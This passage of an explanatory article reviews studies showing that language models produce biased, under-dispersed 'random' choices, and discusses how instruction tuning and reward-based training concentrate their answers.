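Nemotron-3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA, did best but still failed two thirds of the tasks. A casual user might not notice the problem because, as the first column shows, one or two answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always look plausible. The bias shows only when many answers turn out to be alike.

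Newer and larger models did not generally do better. GPT-4o, from 2024, beat GPT-5.4, and the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters passed five times as many tasks as the one with 397 billion. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) also reports that using larger or more advanced models, such as Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.0 Pro, did not fix the failures it found.

Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large scored low because they send each input through only a few of their many subnetworks, which might make their answers less varied. This seems doubtful, since Nemotron-3 Super and DeepSeek-V3.2 also do this and scored near the top.

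The shuffling tasks are scored only on which item comes first in the shuffled list. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly passed none of them, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small models, including Llama-3.2-1B, each passed about 37%. The wording may have lowered some models' scores. One prompt uses the phrase "one possible uniform random shuffle", and a model that gives the same valid shuffle every time has arguably followed that instruction.

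Temperature made more difference here than in Yang and Zhang's coin experiment. Nemotron-3 Super passed 5.2% of the text and code tasks at temperature 0.1, 34.2% at 1 and 39.6% at 1.2, with no further improvement at 1.5. Many of these tasks have dozens of plausible answers, and a higher temperature spreads the probability over more of them.

Reasoning helped only a little when the researchers turned it on for four open models. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising 3.5 percentage points to 23.4% on the text and code tasks, and Qwen3.5-35B didn't improve at all. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, so those two models' scores apply only to answers without it.

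### Tests from the second half of 2026

The newest models in that benchmark date from early 2026. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested six more recent services on 1 September 2026, asking each for six different numbers from 1 to 49. Each service received 200 calls, 50 for each of four wordings. A whole ticket can be counted as one choice from almost 14 million options, ignoring the order of its numbers. If the choices were truly random, only about 1 in 700 sets of 200 tickets would contain a repeat.

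| Model | Valid tickets | Different tickets | Share of the most common ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar (Perplexity) | 200 | 30 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 200 | 8 | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 200 | 36 | 38.0% |
| Mistral Large | 188 | 24 | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 196 | 36 | 26.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 200 | 93 | 22.5% |

Żatuchin did not rule out that some providers store answers and resend them when they receive the same prompt, which would produce repeats regardless of the model's probabilities. Stored answers can't fully explain the repeats from Grok 4.5, which gave 36 different tickets in 50 calls with one of the wordings. They remain a possible explanation for GPT-5.6 Luna, which returned the same ticket in 96% of calls with two of the wordings.

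The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Grok 4.5's most common ticket made up 8% of its answers when the prompt asked for six random numbers, but 72% when it asked for lottery numbers, although the task is the same. Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026), in *Prompting Luck*, found a similar effect when they had GPT-OSS-20B act as a slot machine with numbers from 1 to 10. In one version of the game, the number 10 made up 1.7% of the results. Mentioning it as a "lucky number" raised its share to 15.9%, while mentioning 10 o'clock had no such effect. A frequency measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another prompt that asks for the same thing.

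In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (October 2026) told GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash that each was one member of a group and had to choose "participate" with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. Both models had reasoning available. The researchers ran 64 groups of four separate calls. GPT-6 Sol participated in 3% of its answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash in none. Over 256 calls, a model that followed the instruction would be expected to participate 33% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The results are close to what Yang and Zhang's step would predict for a target below 50%.

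When each prompt also contained a long random identifier for the agent, the models tended to participate if the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When the models were told to choose at random, GPT-6 Sol's participation rate was 67 percentage points higher for those identifiers than for the rest, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's was 38 points higher. Without that instruction, the tendency was stronger for both models, and their overall participation rates came close to one third.

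A rate near the target doesn't by itself show that a model chose at random. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated the prompts that had identifiers but no instruction to randomize, the models gave the same answer in 91% to 96% of cases. Independent draws at the same rates would have matched in 54% to 57%. Most of the variation had therefore come from the identifiers, and someone who knew the rule linking identifiers to answers could usually have predicted the choice from the identifier.

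## Does a series of choices in one response come out more random?

When a user asks for many random choices in one response, the frequencies are often closer to the target than when each choice comes from an independent call. A model can achieve this without any random draw by making later choices offset earlier ones, so closer frequencies don't necessarily mean the choices are more random.

GPT-4 tends to alternate between heads and tails when it simulates a series of coin flips. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) measured the probability it gave to heads at different points in a series. That probability was 1.000 for the first flip, 0.001 after a single head, 0.996 after a single tail, and 0.868 after heads then tails. A series drawn from such probabilities would open with heads, tails, heads, tails, heads about 81% of the time, compared with 3% for a fair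 coin.

### Seeing the earlier answers

The same balancing occurs across the turns of a conversation, where the earlier answers are also visible. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in one long one. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but gave every digit about 10% of the time in one long conversation. Across all the random-choice questions, the share of GPT-4o's favorite answer fell from 0.77 in separate conversations to 0.29 in one long one, which is close to chance.

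GPT-4o balanced its answers much more when the prompt called for randomness than when it asked for a preference, such as a favorite digit. For preference questions, the share of the top answer fell only from 0.89 to 0.68. This suggests that GPT-4o was not simply avoiding repetition.

In one experiment in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly picked a number from 0 to 9. When the prompt listed all its earlier picks, the model chose each number about equally often, but it tended to jump away from its latest pick. When the prompt listed only the latest pick, it mostly alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2. The model apparently needed the full list to balance its picks by choosing numbers that had come up less often.

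The researchers also had models write 1,024 values in one response. The models often produced the wrong number of values, and some series repeated the same pattern every ten values. Across many responses, the first value was still biased, as one would expect, because the model had no earlier values to correct for.

### A thousand numbers at once

The largest direct comparison is the January 2026 audit by Zhao and colleagues. They asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 probability distributions, first in one response and then in 1,000 independent calls. The distributions ranged from a coin that gives 1 with 70% probability to heavy-tailed ones, where extreme values are fairly common. All the models ran at temperature 1 without a code tool.

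For distributions over whole numbers, the researchers used a chi-square test, which compares how often each value occurs with how often it should. For continuous ones they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against 1,000 numbers from an ordinary random number generator. A model failed if chance alone would produce so large a discrepancy less than once in 100 tries. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, this means that the share of numbers below any given value can be off by about 7 percentage points. This table shows how many of the 15 distributions each model passed:

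| Model | One response | Independent calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

The median model passed one of the distributions (7%) when it wrote a series in one response. In independent calls, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the 70% coin. Most of the others appear to have answered 1 nearly every time, consistent with the step curves that Yang and Zhang found for single choices.

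So a series was better than independent calls, but still poor. For an even spread between 0 and 1, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the numbers would have to move to match the target. A model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. The distance was typically about 0.15 in independent calls, and 0.01 or 0.02 for the best models in a series.

The pass counts are uncertain, because each seems to rest on a single response per distribution. They also depend on temperature. GPT-4o passed six distributions at temperature 1 but none at 0.2 or 0.5. At 1.2 it passed four, and for three others it wrote text that the researchers couldn't read as numbers.

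More importantly, both tests ignore order, as total variation distance does. A response that counted upward from 0.001 to 1.000 in equal steps would pass the test for an even spread. A pass shows only that the totals are about right, so even GPT-4o's six passes don't show that it drew the numbers at random.

Longer series didn't keep improving. Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 write between 50 and 2,000 numbers, and describe the error E of a series of length N as

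E(N) = E(N₀) − correction(N) + drift(N)

Here N₀ is the shortest length tested, correction is the largest drop in error from N₀ at any length up to N, and drift is the rise in error since its lowest point. The equation is true by definition, so it describes the pattern without explaining it. The models corrected their errors at first, but drift grew steadily beyond about 1,000 numbers. The researchers also report a slower rise in error for independent calls, which is puzzling because those calls share no text and their error should level off at a fixed bias.

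Models also failed at more practical tasks when each call was independent. Six models each wrote 1,000 medical quiz questions, one per call, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. Asked to describe people wearing coats, with seven equally likely coat colors, Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green. A model that wrote all the questions or descriptions in one response could at least detect such an imbalance.

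### Two, three and ten choices

Yang and Zhang examined each choice in shorter series. They asked models for two, three or ten digits in one response, where each digit should be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With two digits, the first jumped from 0 to 1 as p passed 50%, just as a single choice did. The second compensated for the first. It was nearly always 1 when p was 49%, and dropped back to nearly always 0 just above 50%. All five models they tested showed this pattern.

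The average of the two digits was therefore closer to the target than either digit alone. To measure this, Yang and Zhang took the area between the actual share of ones, r(p), and the requested share, and scaled it so that a perfect step scores 1:

S = 4 ∫ |r(p) − p| dp, for p from 0 to 1

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the S of the average over the whole series fell from 0.501 with two digits to 0.246 with three and 0.138 with ten. The researchers took this to suggest that the average would approach the requested share in even longer series.

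A model could get such scores without any randomness by always writing the number of ones closest to the expected number. With two digits, it would write no ones when p is below 25%, a single one when p is between 25% and 75%, and two ones above that. With D digits, its average rises in steps as p increases, and S is exactly 1/D, which is 0.5 for two digits, 0.333 for three and 0.1 for ten. Gemini's score was almost identical to this model's for two digits, somewhat better for three and somewhat worse for ten. The falling scores are therefore no evidence that Gemini drew more of its choices at random.

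The later digits in a long series were individually not much closer to the requested probability than the first. Even the tenth of ten was far off, so using only the last digit doesn't solve the problem.

### Too little variation

The number of ones per response reveals the missing randomness. If each of ten choices has an independent 15% chance of being a 1, the chance of getting exactly k ones is

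P(k) = C(10, k) · 0.15ᵏ · 0.85¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to place k ones among ten positions. This gives no ones about 20% of the time, a single one 35%, two 28%, and three or more 18%. Yang and Zhang ran this prompt 1,000 times with each of five models. Most of the models wrote exactly one 1 in the bulk of their responses. Qwen 3 wrote none in 98.8% of its responses.

Statisticians call this under-dispersion: the totals vary less from one series to the next than they would if the choices were independent. It can be large even when the average is close to the target. For example, a model that always writes exactly one 1 in a series of ten has an average share of 10%, which is a total variation distance of only 0.05 from the target of 15%. But the distance between its distribution of totals and the one that independent choices with a 15% chance of a 1 would produce is 0.65.

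The difference matters to anyone who uses a model for simulation. Suppose a factory has ten machines, each with a 15% chance of breaking down in a given month. Two or more will break down in 46% of months. A planner who relied on a model that always reports a single breakdown would keep one spare part and run short almost half the time.

Compensation between choices causes under-dispersion directly. If n choices each have probability p, the variance of their total is

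Var(total) = n·p·(1 − p) + the sum of the covariances between different choices

If the choices are independent, their covariances are zero, and the total of ten choices, each with a 15% chance of being 1, has a variance of 1.275. If a 1 makes later 1s less likely, the covariances are negative and the variance of the total is smaller. The variance is zero if every series has the same total.

Yang and Zhang also considered asking for many answers and then picking one at random, but doubted that this would work because the totals vary too little. That objection seems mistaken. If every response contains exactly one 1 among ten digits, picking a random digit from each response gives independent choices with a 10% chance of a 1. The only error is the five percentage points by which the average was already off. However, picking at random requires an outside random number generator, which could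 have made the original choice.

Under-dispersion appeared in earlier models too. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, collected 200 series of 50 flips for each of 13 stated probabilities of tails. GPT-4's averages followed the stated probability closely, but they varied even less between series than those of an older GPT-3.5 model, which already varied less than a real coin's. The researchers could partly reproduce the older model's series with a simple rule based on the last five flips:

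probability of tails = 2p − (share of tails among the last five flips)

with the result kept between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5 and four of the last five flips were tails, the next flip has only a 20% chance of being tails. When the prompt specified exactly 50%, the models mostly just alternated heads and tails, but at 49% or 51% they didn't.

### How people compare

People make similar mistakes when they invent coin flips, and psychologists have measured these mistakes for decades. Van Koevering and Kleinberg compared the human results with series of 20 flips from six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. More than 94% of the models' series began with heads, as did about 80% of people's.

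They then cut the series into overlapping stretches of eight flips, each with seven places where the outcome can switch. A fair coin switches 3.5 times on average. People switch at about 60% of the places, or 4.2 times. Most models averaged around five switches even at high temperatures, and more at low ones.

The models switched between heads and tails so often that they almost never wrote three heads in a row. About 98% of truly random series of 20 flips contain a run of at least three equal flips, and 77% contain a run of at least four. A series without such runs may look more random to people, but it is less likely to have come from a coin.

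The patterns make the flips predictable. Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted a statistical model that forecasts the eighth flip from the previous seven, and measured its mean squared error with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0. The best forecast for a fair coin is always 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. Earlier researchers' lowest error on human flips was slightly above 0.24, roughly what a forecaster would get by guessing with 60% confidence and being right 60% of the time. Most models' flips were easier to predict than people's. Llama 3 had an error of 0.149, which corresponds to being right about 82% of the time, but Llama 3.1 had an error of 0.248 and was almost as hard to predict as a coin. GPT-3.5 was another partial exception, with occasional long runs and errors close to the human figure at high temperatures.

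Raising the temperature weakened the patterns but also made more responses unusable. At a temperature of 1.5, 80% of Llama 3.1's responses and 45% of GPT-4's contained too few readable flips.

The format of the sequence also affected the results. The smaller version of Llama 3 switched 65% of the time when it separated its flips with spaces, but only 38% of the time when it wrote them as one unbroken string, so its runs went from too short to too long. The subject of the prompt mattered too. When asked to assign 20 patients at random to treatment or control, Llama 3.1 switched 80% of the time. A doctor who noticed this could often guess the next patient's group.

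The models don't seem to copy these series from their training text. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched more than two million documents of the kind that models learn from and found fewer than 20 real series of ten or more coin flips. When they gave a model the opening of a series it had written earlier, its new continuation matched the old one at only about half the positions, as two unrelated series would. However, Llama 3 opened 97% of its series with heads, tails, heads, heads.

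The models in that study are several years old, but newer models also leave recognizable patterns in their series. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) describes a classifier that takes 294 integers between 1 and 355 from a single response and identifies which of 51 models wrote them. It was right 92.7% of the time. The prompts had told the models to avoid counting and repeated blocks. The classifier relied mostly on summary statistics, such as how often each number appears. Removing those lowered its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while removing the part that reads the numbers in order lowered it by 1.5.

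### Example flips and stated odds

Coin flips in a user's prompt can influence a model's next flip, just as the model's own earlier flips do. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of giving example flips and stating the odds. They read the probabilities directly from small open models.

Stating the odds had little effect. After a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time", the base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the percentage. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated chance was 0% or 100%. In one model family, with sizes up to 12 billion parameters, larger models did no better than smaller ones. By contrast, the frontier models that Yang and Zhang tested reacted to a change of a single percentage point, but they did so by switching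 sides completely.

Examples worked better. Three flips from the biased coin already brought Llama 3.1 8B noticeably closer to its true odds, and more flips helped further, but even 100 didn't close the gap. Gupta and colleagues compared the models with Bayesian updating, a standard rule for learning from evidence. The rule keeps a weight for heads, α, and one for tails, β, and predicts heads with probability α / (α + β). After each flip it updates them:

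α ← γα + 1 if the flip was heads, or γα if it was tails

and the same for β with the sides reversed. If γ is 1, every flip counts equally. A smaller γ makes old flips fade, and the total weight of the evidence levels off at 1 / (1 − γ) flips. The best fit for the base Llama 3.1 8B was a γ of 0.88, equivalent to about eight flips. For its instruction-tuned version it was 0.47, or about two. Some forgetting was appropriate here, because the coin in this test changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through. But a model that effectively remembers two flips can't estimate a coin's odds at all precisely.

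*BayesBench* (2026) tested models on longer conversations, showing them 100 coin flips, one per turn, and asking them to predict the next flip each time. The models generally moved toward the side that the evidence favored. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became far too confident and gave one side a probability near 1. The request to predict may explain part of this overconfidence, since always answering heads is the best way to predict a coin that lands heads 75% of the time but a poor way to imitate it.

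A model's own series can become less accurate if the model treats its first few flips as evidence about the coin, because a chance excess of heads then makes further heads more likely. Under the Bayesian rule with γ = 1 and both weights starting at 1, a series in which each flip updates the odds of the next has a 1 in 11 chance of being ten heads in a row, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a fair coin. This is the opposite of under-dispersion. Something similar happened when Bigelow and colleagues asked two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for flips with more than a 50% chance of tails, and most of the series ended up repeating tails.

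## Why are the choices biased when models can state the right frequencies?

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how well models state distributions and how well they sample from the same ones. Their main model was GPT-4o, which they ran at temperature 1 with 200 independent calls per prompt. When they asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. For a range of 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls, and for a coin flip, it answered heads in 85%.

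The researchers then put five target distributions in the prompt: an even spread over the digits 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven distributions over five options. Eight versions of the prompt asked for one draw per call. Some were plain requests, while others added 20 example draws or a sampling procedure to follow. The mean total variation distance from the targets was at least 0.43 for all eight. Two other versions asked for the distribution itself, one as a list of 20 draws and the other as a set of probabilities. The mean distance was 0.03 for both.

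To score the written probabilities, the researchers drew 200 values from them with an ordinary random number generator. Chance alone would put such a sample about 0.04 away from these targets, so the probabilities themselves were probably right. The lists are poor evidence of randomness, because GPT-4o put the 20 items in almost the same order every time it wrote a list for the same target, and the bias returned when the researchers asked for a list of one item.

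Five newer models had the same problem: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Their lists of 20 were never more than 0.05 from the target, but their single draws were more than 0.20 away in 21 of 25 combinations of model and target. The strength of the bias varied a lot. When asked for an integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time.

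### Stating a target can be mere reading

The prompts contained the target frequencies, so GPT-4o only had to repeat them to write "A: 0.7, B: 0.3". Its own distribution of answers to the 70/30 prompt was 100% A, and the researchers didn't ask it to report that. The correct statements therefore don't show that the model knew how its answers were distributed.

One of the eight prompts for single draws gave GPT-4o this missing knowledge. It listed how often the model had given each answer in 200 earlier runs, for example the digit 3 in 94.5% of them, and asked it to produce the target distribution instead. This reduced the bias only slightly, with a mean distance of 0.47 compared with 0.52 for a plain request.

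In a further experiment, GPT-4o had to supply the frequencies itself. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, giving each call a persona with attributes such as age, education and party. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, with 100 personas per question. The combined answers were 0.46 away from those of real respondents. When the researchers instead asked for the distribution of answers in the population in a single call, the distance was 0.22. Estimating that distribution requires knowledge of American public opinion, but not of GPT-4o's own answers.

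The survey results also suggest that draws can fail even when the model knows the right frequencies. Across the questions, the error of the stated distribution had almost no correlation with the error of the combined answers (0.008). Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, the combined answers were less accurate than the stated distributions. The answers varied too little. When the researchers repeated each of 100 pairs of persona and question 50 times, 57 pairs got the same answer every time. Randomly changing the order of the options and the wording of the question lowered the distance from 0.46 to 0.36, but a separate program made those random choices.

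Small models can fail at stating probabilities as well as at sampling from them. Arabi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could name the type and parameters of a distribution correctly at least 90% of the time for five of six common types. But the model was worse at computing a distribution's values. When they asked it to write out the probabilities for a different set of targets, the median distance from the target was 0.71, no better than for its draws.

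### The error comes before the draw

For a 70/30 split, the logits of A and B should differ by about 0.85. When the prompt didn't mention any frequencies, GPT-4o's gap was 6.5 in favor of A. Telling it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time widened the gap to 14.75. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues also swapped the percentages, and all 200 answers changed from A to B. GPT-4o evidently used the instruction only to work out which option was more likely. Yang and Zhang found the same step when they varied a requested percentage. Another prompt specified 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4. The model never gave a forbidden digit, but it gave the same permitted one every time.

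The error is therefore in the network's probabilities, as in Ansari's tests. Arabi and colleagues found the same for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its exact probabilities had a median distance of 0.37 from the targets, across 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes each. These results don't explain how training produced such probabilities.

### Do models copy human favorites?

People have favorite numbers too, and models learn from text that people wrote. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka combined four surveys in which 1,770 people named a number from 0 to 9, and 28.4% chose 7. They conjectured that people rule out the ends of the range, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3 because they want their answer to look spontaneous. Ansari compares this work with the behavior of open models.

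Instruction-tuned models match parts of this account. Ansari ran 33 tests on them for each range, some with the same model in two prompt formats. For the range 1 to 10, the most likely answer was 7 in 28 of the 33 tests. The models almost never gave the first or last number of any range. But they didn't avoid midpoints, and for the range 1 to 5 the most likely answer was 3 in 30 of the 33 tests. The range 1 to 100 was the only one where most of them clearly preferred odd numbers. They also avoided multiples of 10, which the psychologists' account doesn't predict and base models don't do.

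The individual favorites match human ones even less. Between 1 and 20, the number 17 was the favorite in only 2 of the 33 tests, though it is popularly thought to be the number people choose most often, while 14 was the favorite in 12. Between 1 and 100, the most common favorite was 42, in 13 tests, but Ansari had no human data for that range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where 42 is the answer to everything, may be part of the reason.

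The size of the bias is a bigger problem for this explanation. A model that copied the human frequencies would answer 7 about 28% of the time, but GPT-4o did so 97% of the time. Its answers stayed concentrated on one number even when its favorite was forbidden. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls, and when they ruled out 7 in the smaller range, it picked 3 in 71%. Human habits may influence which number the model favors, but something else must make it choose that number so often.

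### What instruction tuning changes

To see what instruction tuning does to single draws, Jang and colleagues compared three open base models with their instruction-tuned versions. This table shows the mean total variation distance over the same five kinds of target as before:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

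A model that always gave one of the most likely options would score exactly 0.54 on these targets, and the tuned Qwen model's score on each target matches this. The tuned Llama model was less extreme. It came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, closer than its base model did, but was 0.41 away from the fair-coin target, so one side came up about 91% of the time.

The comparison has a weakness. Base models don't reliably follow a bare instruction, so the researchers gave them three example questions with answers, while the tuned models got none. To rule out an effect of the prompt, they ran another experiment in which only the weights changed. They took the difference between the tuned and the base weights, and added a fraction α of it to the base model:

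θ(α) = θ(base) + α · (θ(tuned) − θ(base))

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 moves the weights past the tuned model in the same direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at α = 1 and 0.519 at α = 1.25. The average probability of the top answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 over the same range. The distance for OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, barely changed up to α = 0.25, but then rose from 0.234 to 0.410. The prompt was the same throughout, so the change in weights must have caused the increase.

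More training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model and was then trained on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. Its mean distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

OLMo-2's developers released a version after every stage of tuning, which shows where the error grows. The base model's distance was 0.236. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, raised it to 0.321. Direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, then raised it to 0.411. Finally, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check raised it to 0.442. Each stage built on the previous one, so these figures don't show what any stage would have done alone.

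Ansari found the same pattern in a larger set of models. When asked to pick an integer from 1 to 30, the tuned model chose less evenly than its base model in all 15 pairs that gave usable answers. The distance from an even spread rose least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.135 to 0.966. All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and several come from the same developers, so the pairs are not 15 independent cases.

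Tuning can change which number a model favors instead of strengthening an existing preference. Gemma 3 4B's base model gave 17 slightly less than its fair share, but the tuned version answered 17 almost every time. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 the highest probability, 17.8%, but after tuning it gave 15 a probability of 99.3% and almost never answered 17.

In an earlier comparison, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) collected 1,500 integers from 0 to 10 from two sizes of Llama 3.1, the larger with 70 billion parameters, and from four tuned versions of each. The base models already answered 7 slightly more often than any other number. By a chi-square measure, the tuned versions were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models. Meta's own tuned version was the farthest from even and answered 7 most of the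 time, while a version with only supervised fine-tuning was the closest of the four. The larger models were less even than the smaller ones, with or without tuning.

West and Potts also asked for ten integers in one response. Truly random series of this kind most often contain three repeats, and so did the series from both base models. Series from all the tuned versions most often contained none, which should happen in only about one random series in 650. Avoiding repeats also made the tuned models' overall frequencies more even, as in other studies of series in one response.

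### Base models have biases of their own

The base models are worse samplers than their lower distances suggest. In the comparison by Jang and colleagues, a model that ignored every target and chose evenly among the options would have an average distance of 0.18, slightly better than the base models' 0.19 to 0.20. On the two uneven targets with five options, such a model would be 0.40 and 0.30 away, and the base models were 0.30 to 0.37 away. The base models did respond to the 70/30 target, and Mistral's came within 0.03 of it. But much of their advantage over tuned models comes from spreading their answers out, whatever the prompt asks for. This fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that stating a coin's odds had little effect on base models.

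Base models don't spread their answers evenly either. In Ansari's tests, 7 was already the most common answer between 1 and 10 in 11 of 16 base models. They gave the first and last numbers of a range 30% to 60% as often as the average number in between. For two of the Qwen base models, the distance from an even spread over 30 integers was close to 0.5, larger than for the tuned SmolLM2 model.

One study suggests that language models have a built-in limit on randomness. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how uneven a model's next-token distributions are when the prompt means nothing, for example when it is empty or consists of nonsense syllables. The score is

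ED(p) = 1 − H(p) / log V

where H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its spread, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It is 0 if every token is equally likely and 1 if a single token is certain. Three large models averaged about 0.30 on meaningless prompts and 0.34 on ordinary ones. Hryszko concludes that most of the unevenness comes from the weights and that no prompt can remove it.

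However, this floor has little to do with coin flips. A perfect flip gives two tokens a probability of one half each and every other token zero. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that distribution scores 0.94, so a model must score far above the floor to flip a coin fairly. The three models were also instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from these scores what the models were like before tuning.

The averages are hard to interpret because part of the data may be faulty. Within a text, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.44, which is nearly the largest possible for numbers between 0 and 1 with such an average, so most scores must have been close to 0 or 1. A score close to 0 means that almost any token could come next, which is implausible for models that write fluent text.

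### What each kind of training rewards

Base models learn by minimizing log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. If option i follows a certain text with frequency qᵢ, and the model gives it probability pᵢ, the average loss is

L(p) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

Average log loss is lowest when the model gives each option a probability equal to its frequency in the text. Suppose that 70% of the coin flips in some text are heads. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.76 if the probability is 0.9 and to 2.07 if it is 0.999, because the model gives tails too little probability. Log loss therefore penalizes false certainty, but it also pushes the model toward the frequencies in the text, and people may write "heads" more often than real coins land on heads.

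Reinforcement learning maximizes reward instead. If answer i earns a reward rᵢ, the expected reward is

J(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ

The expected reward J is linear in the answer probabilities, so it is maximized by always giving the answer with the highest reward. If heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.9, J is 0.9 + 0.1 · p(heads), which is highest when the model always answers heads. The only exception is a tie for the highest reward. Every split between the tied answers then gives the same J, so the reward doesn't favor a 50/50 split over any other.

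A similar calculation would produce the step that Yang and Zhang found. Suppose a model must guess the color of a ball drawn from an urn in which 70% of the balls are red, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess. If it guesses red with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which increases with p, so it should always guess red. If fewer than half the balls were red, it should never guess red. A model that learned from many questions with one right answer might treat a request for a 70/30 draw in the same way. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why stating the percentages made GPT-4o more certain of A.

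The same pressure is harmless when a model has to state a distribution, because the model should put nearly all its probability on the correct statement anyway. In the Llama pair, tuning lowered the mean distance from 0.08 to 0.06 for lists of 20 but raised it from 0.19 to 0.34 for single draws.

Ties can break down during training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized model that changes its logits in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The ratio of two answers then changes over training time t according to

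d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the reward for answer i minus the current average reward. Suppose that heads has a probability of 50%, tails 40% and an unusable reply 10%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so heads and tails both have an a of 0.1. But heads gets a push of 0.05 and tails one of only 0.04, and heads pulls further ahead even though it earns no more than tails.

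Sinha and colleagues conclude that training on expected reward inevitably concentrates the answers, but their formula allows an exception. If heads and tails are the only possible answers and earn exactly the same reward, both values of a are zero and training doesn't change the split between them.

### A penalty for changing too much

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, such as the one before reinforcement learning. If bᵢ is the earlier model's probability for answer i, training then maximizes

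J(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ − β Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / bᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative for each probability to zero while keeping their sum at 1. The best pᵢ is proportional to bᵢ · exp(rᵢ / β), so the ratio of two answers is

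p(A) / p(B) = (b(A) / b(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With a penalty, the best distribution no longer has to put everything on one answer. But small differences in reward can still skew it heavily, because they are divided by β and then exponentiated. Suppose the earlier model flips a fair coin, and heads earns 0.1 more reward than tails. If β is 0.1, the best distribution is 73% heads and 27% tails. If β is 0.01, the logit gap is 10 and tails comes up about once in 22,000 flips.

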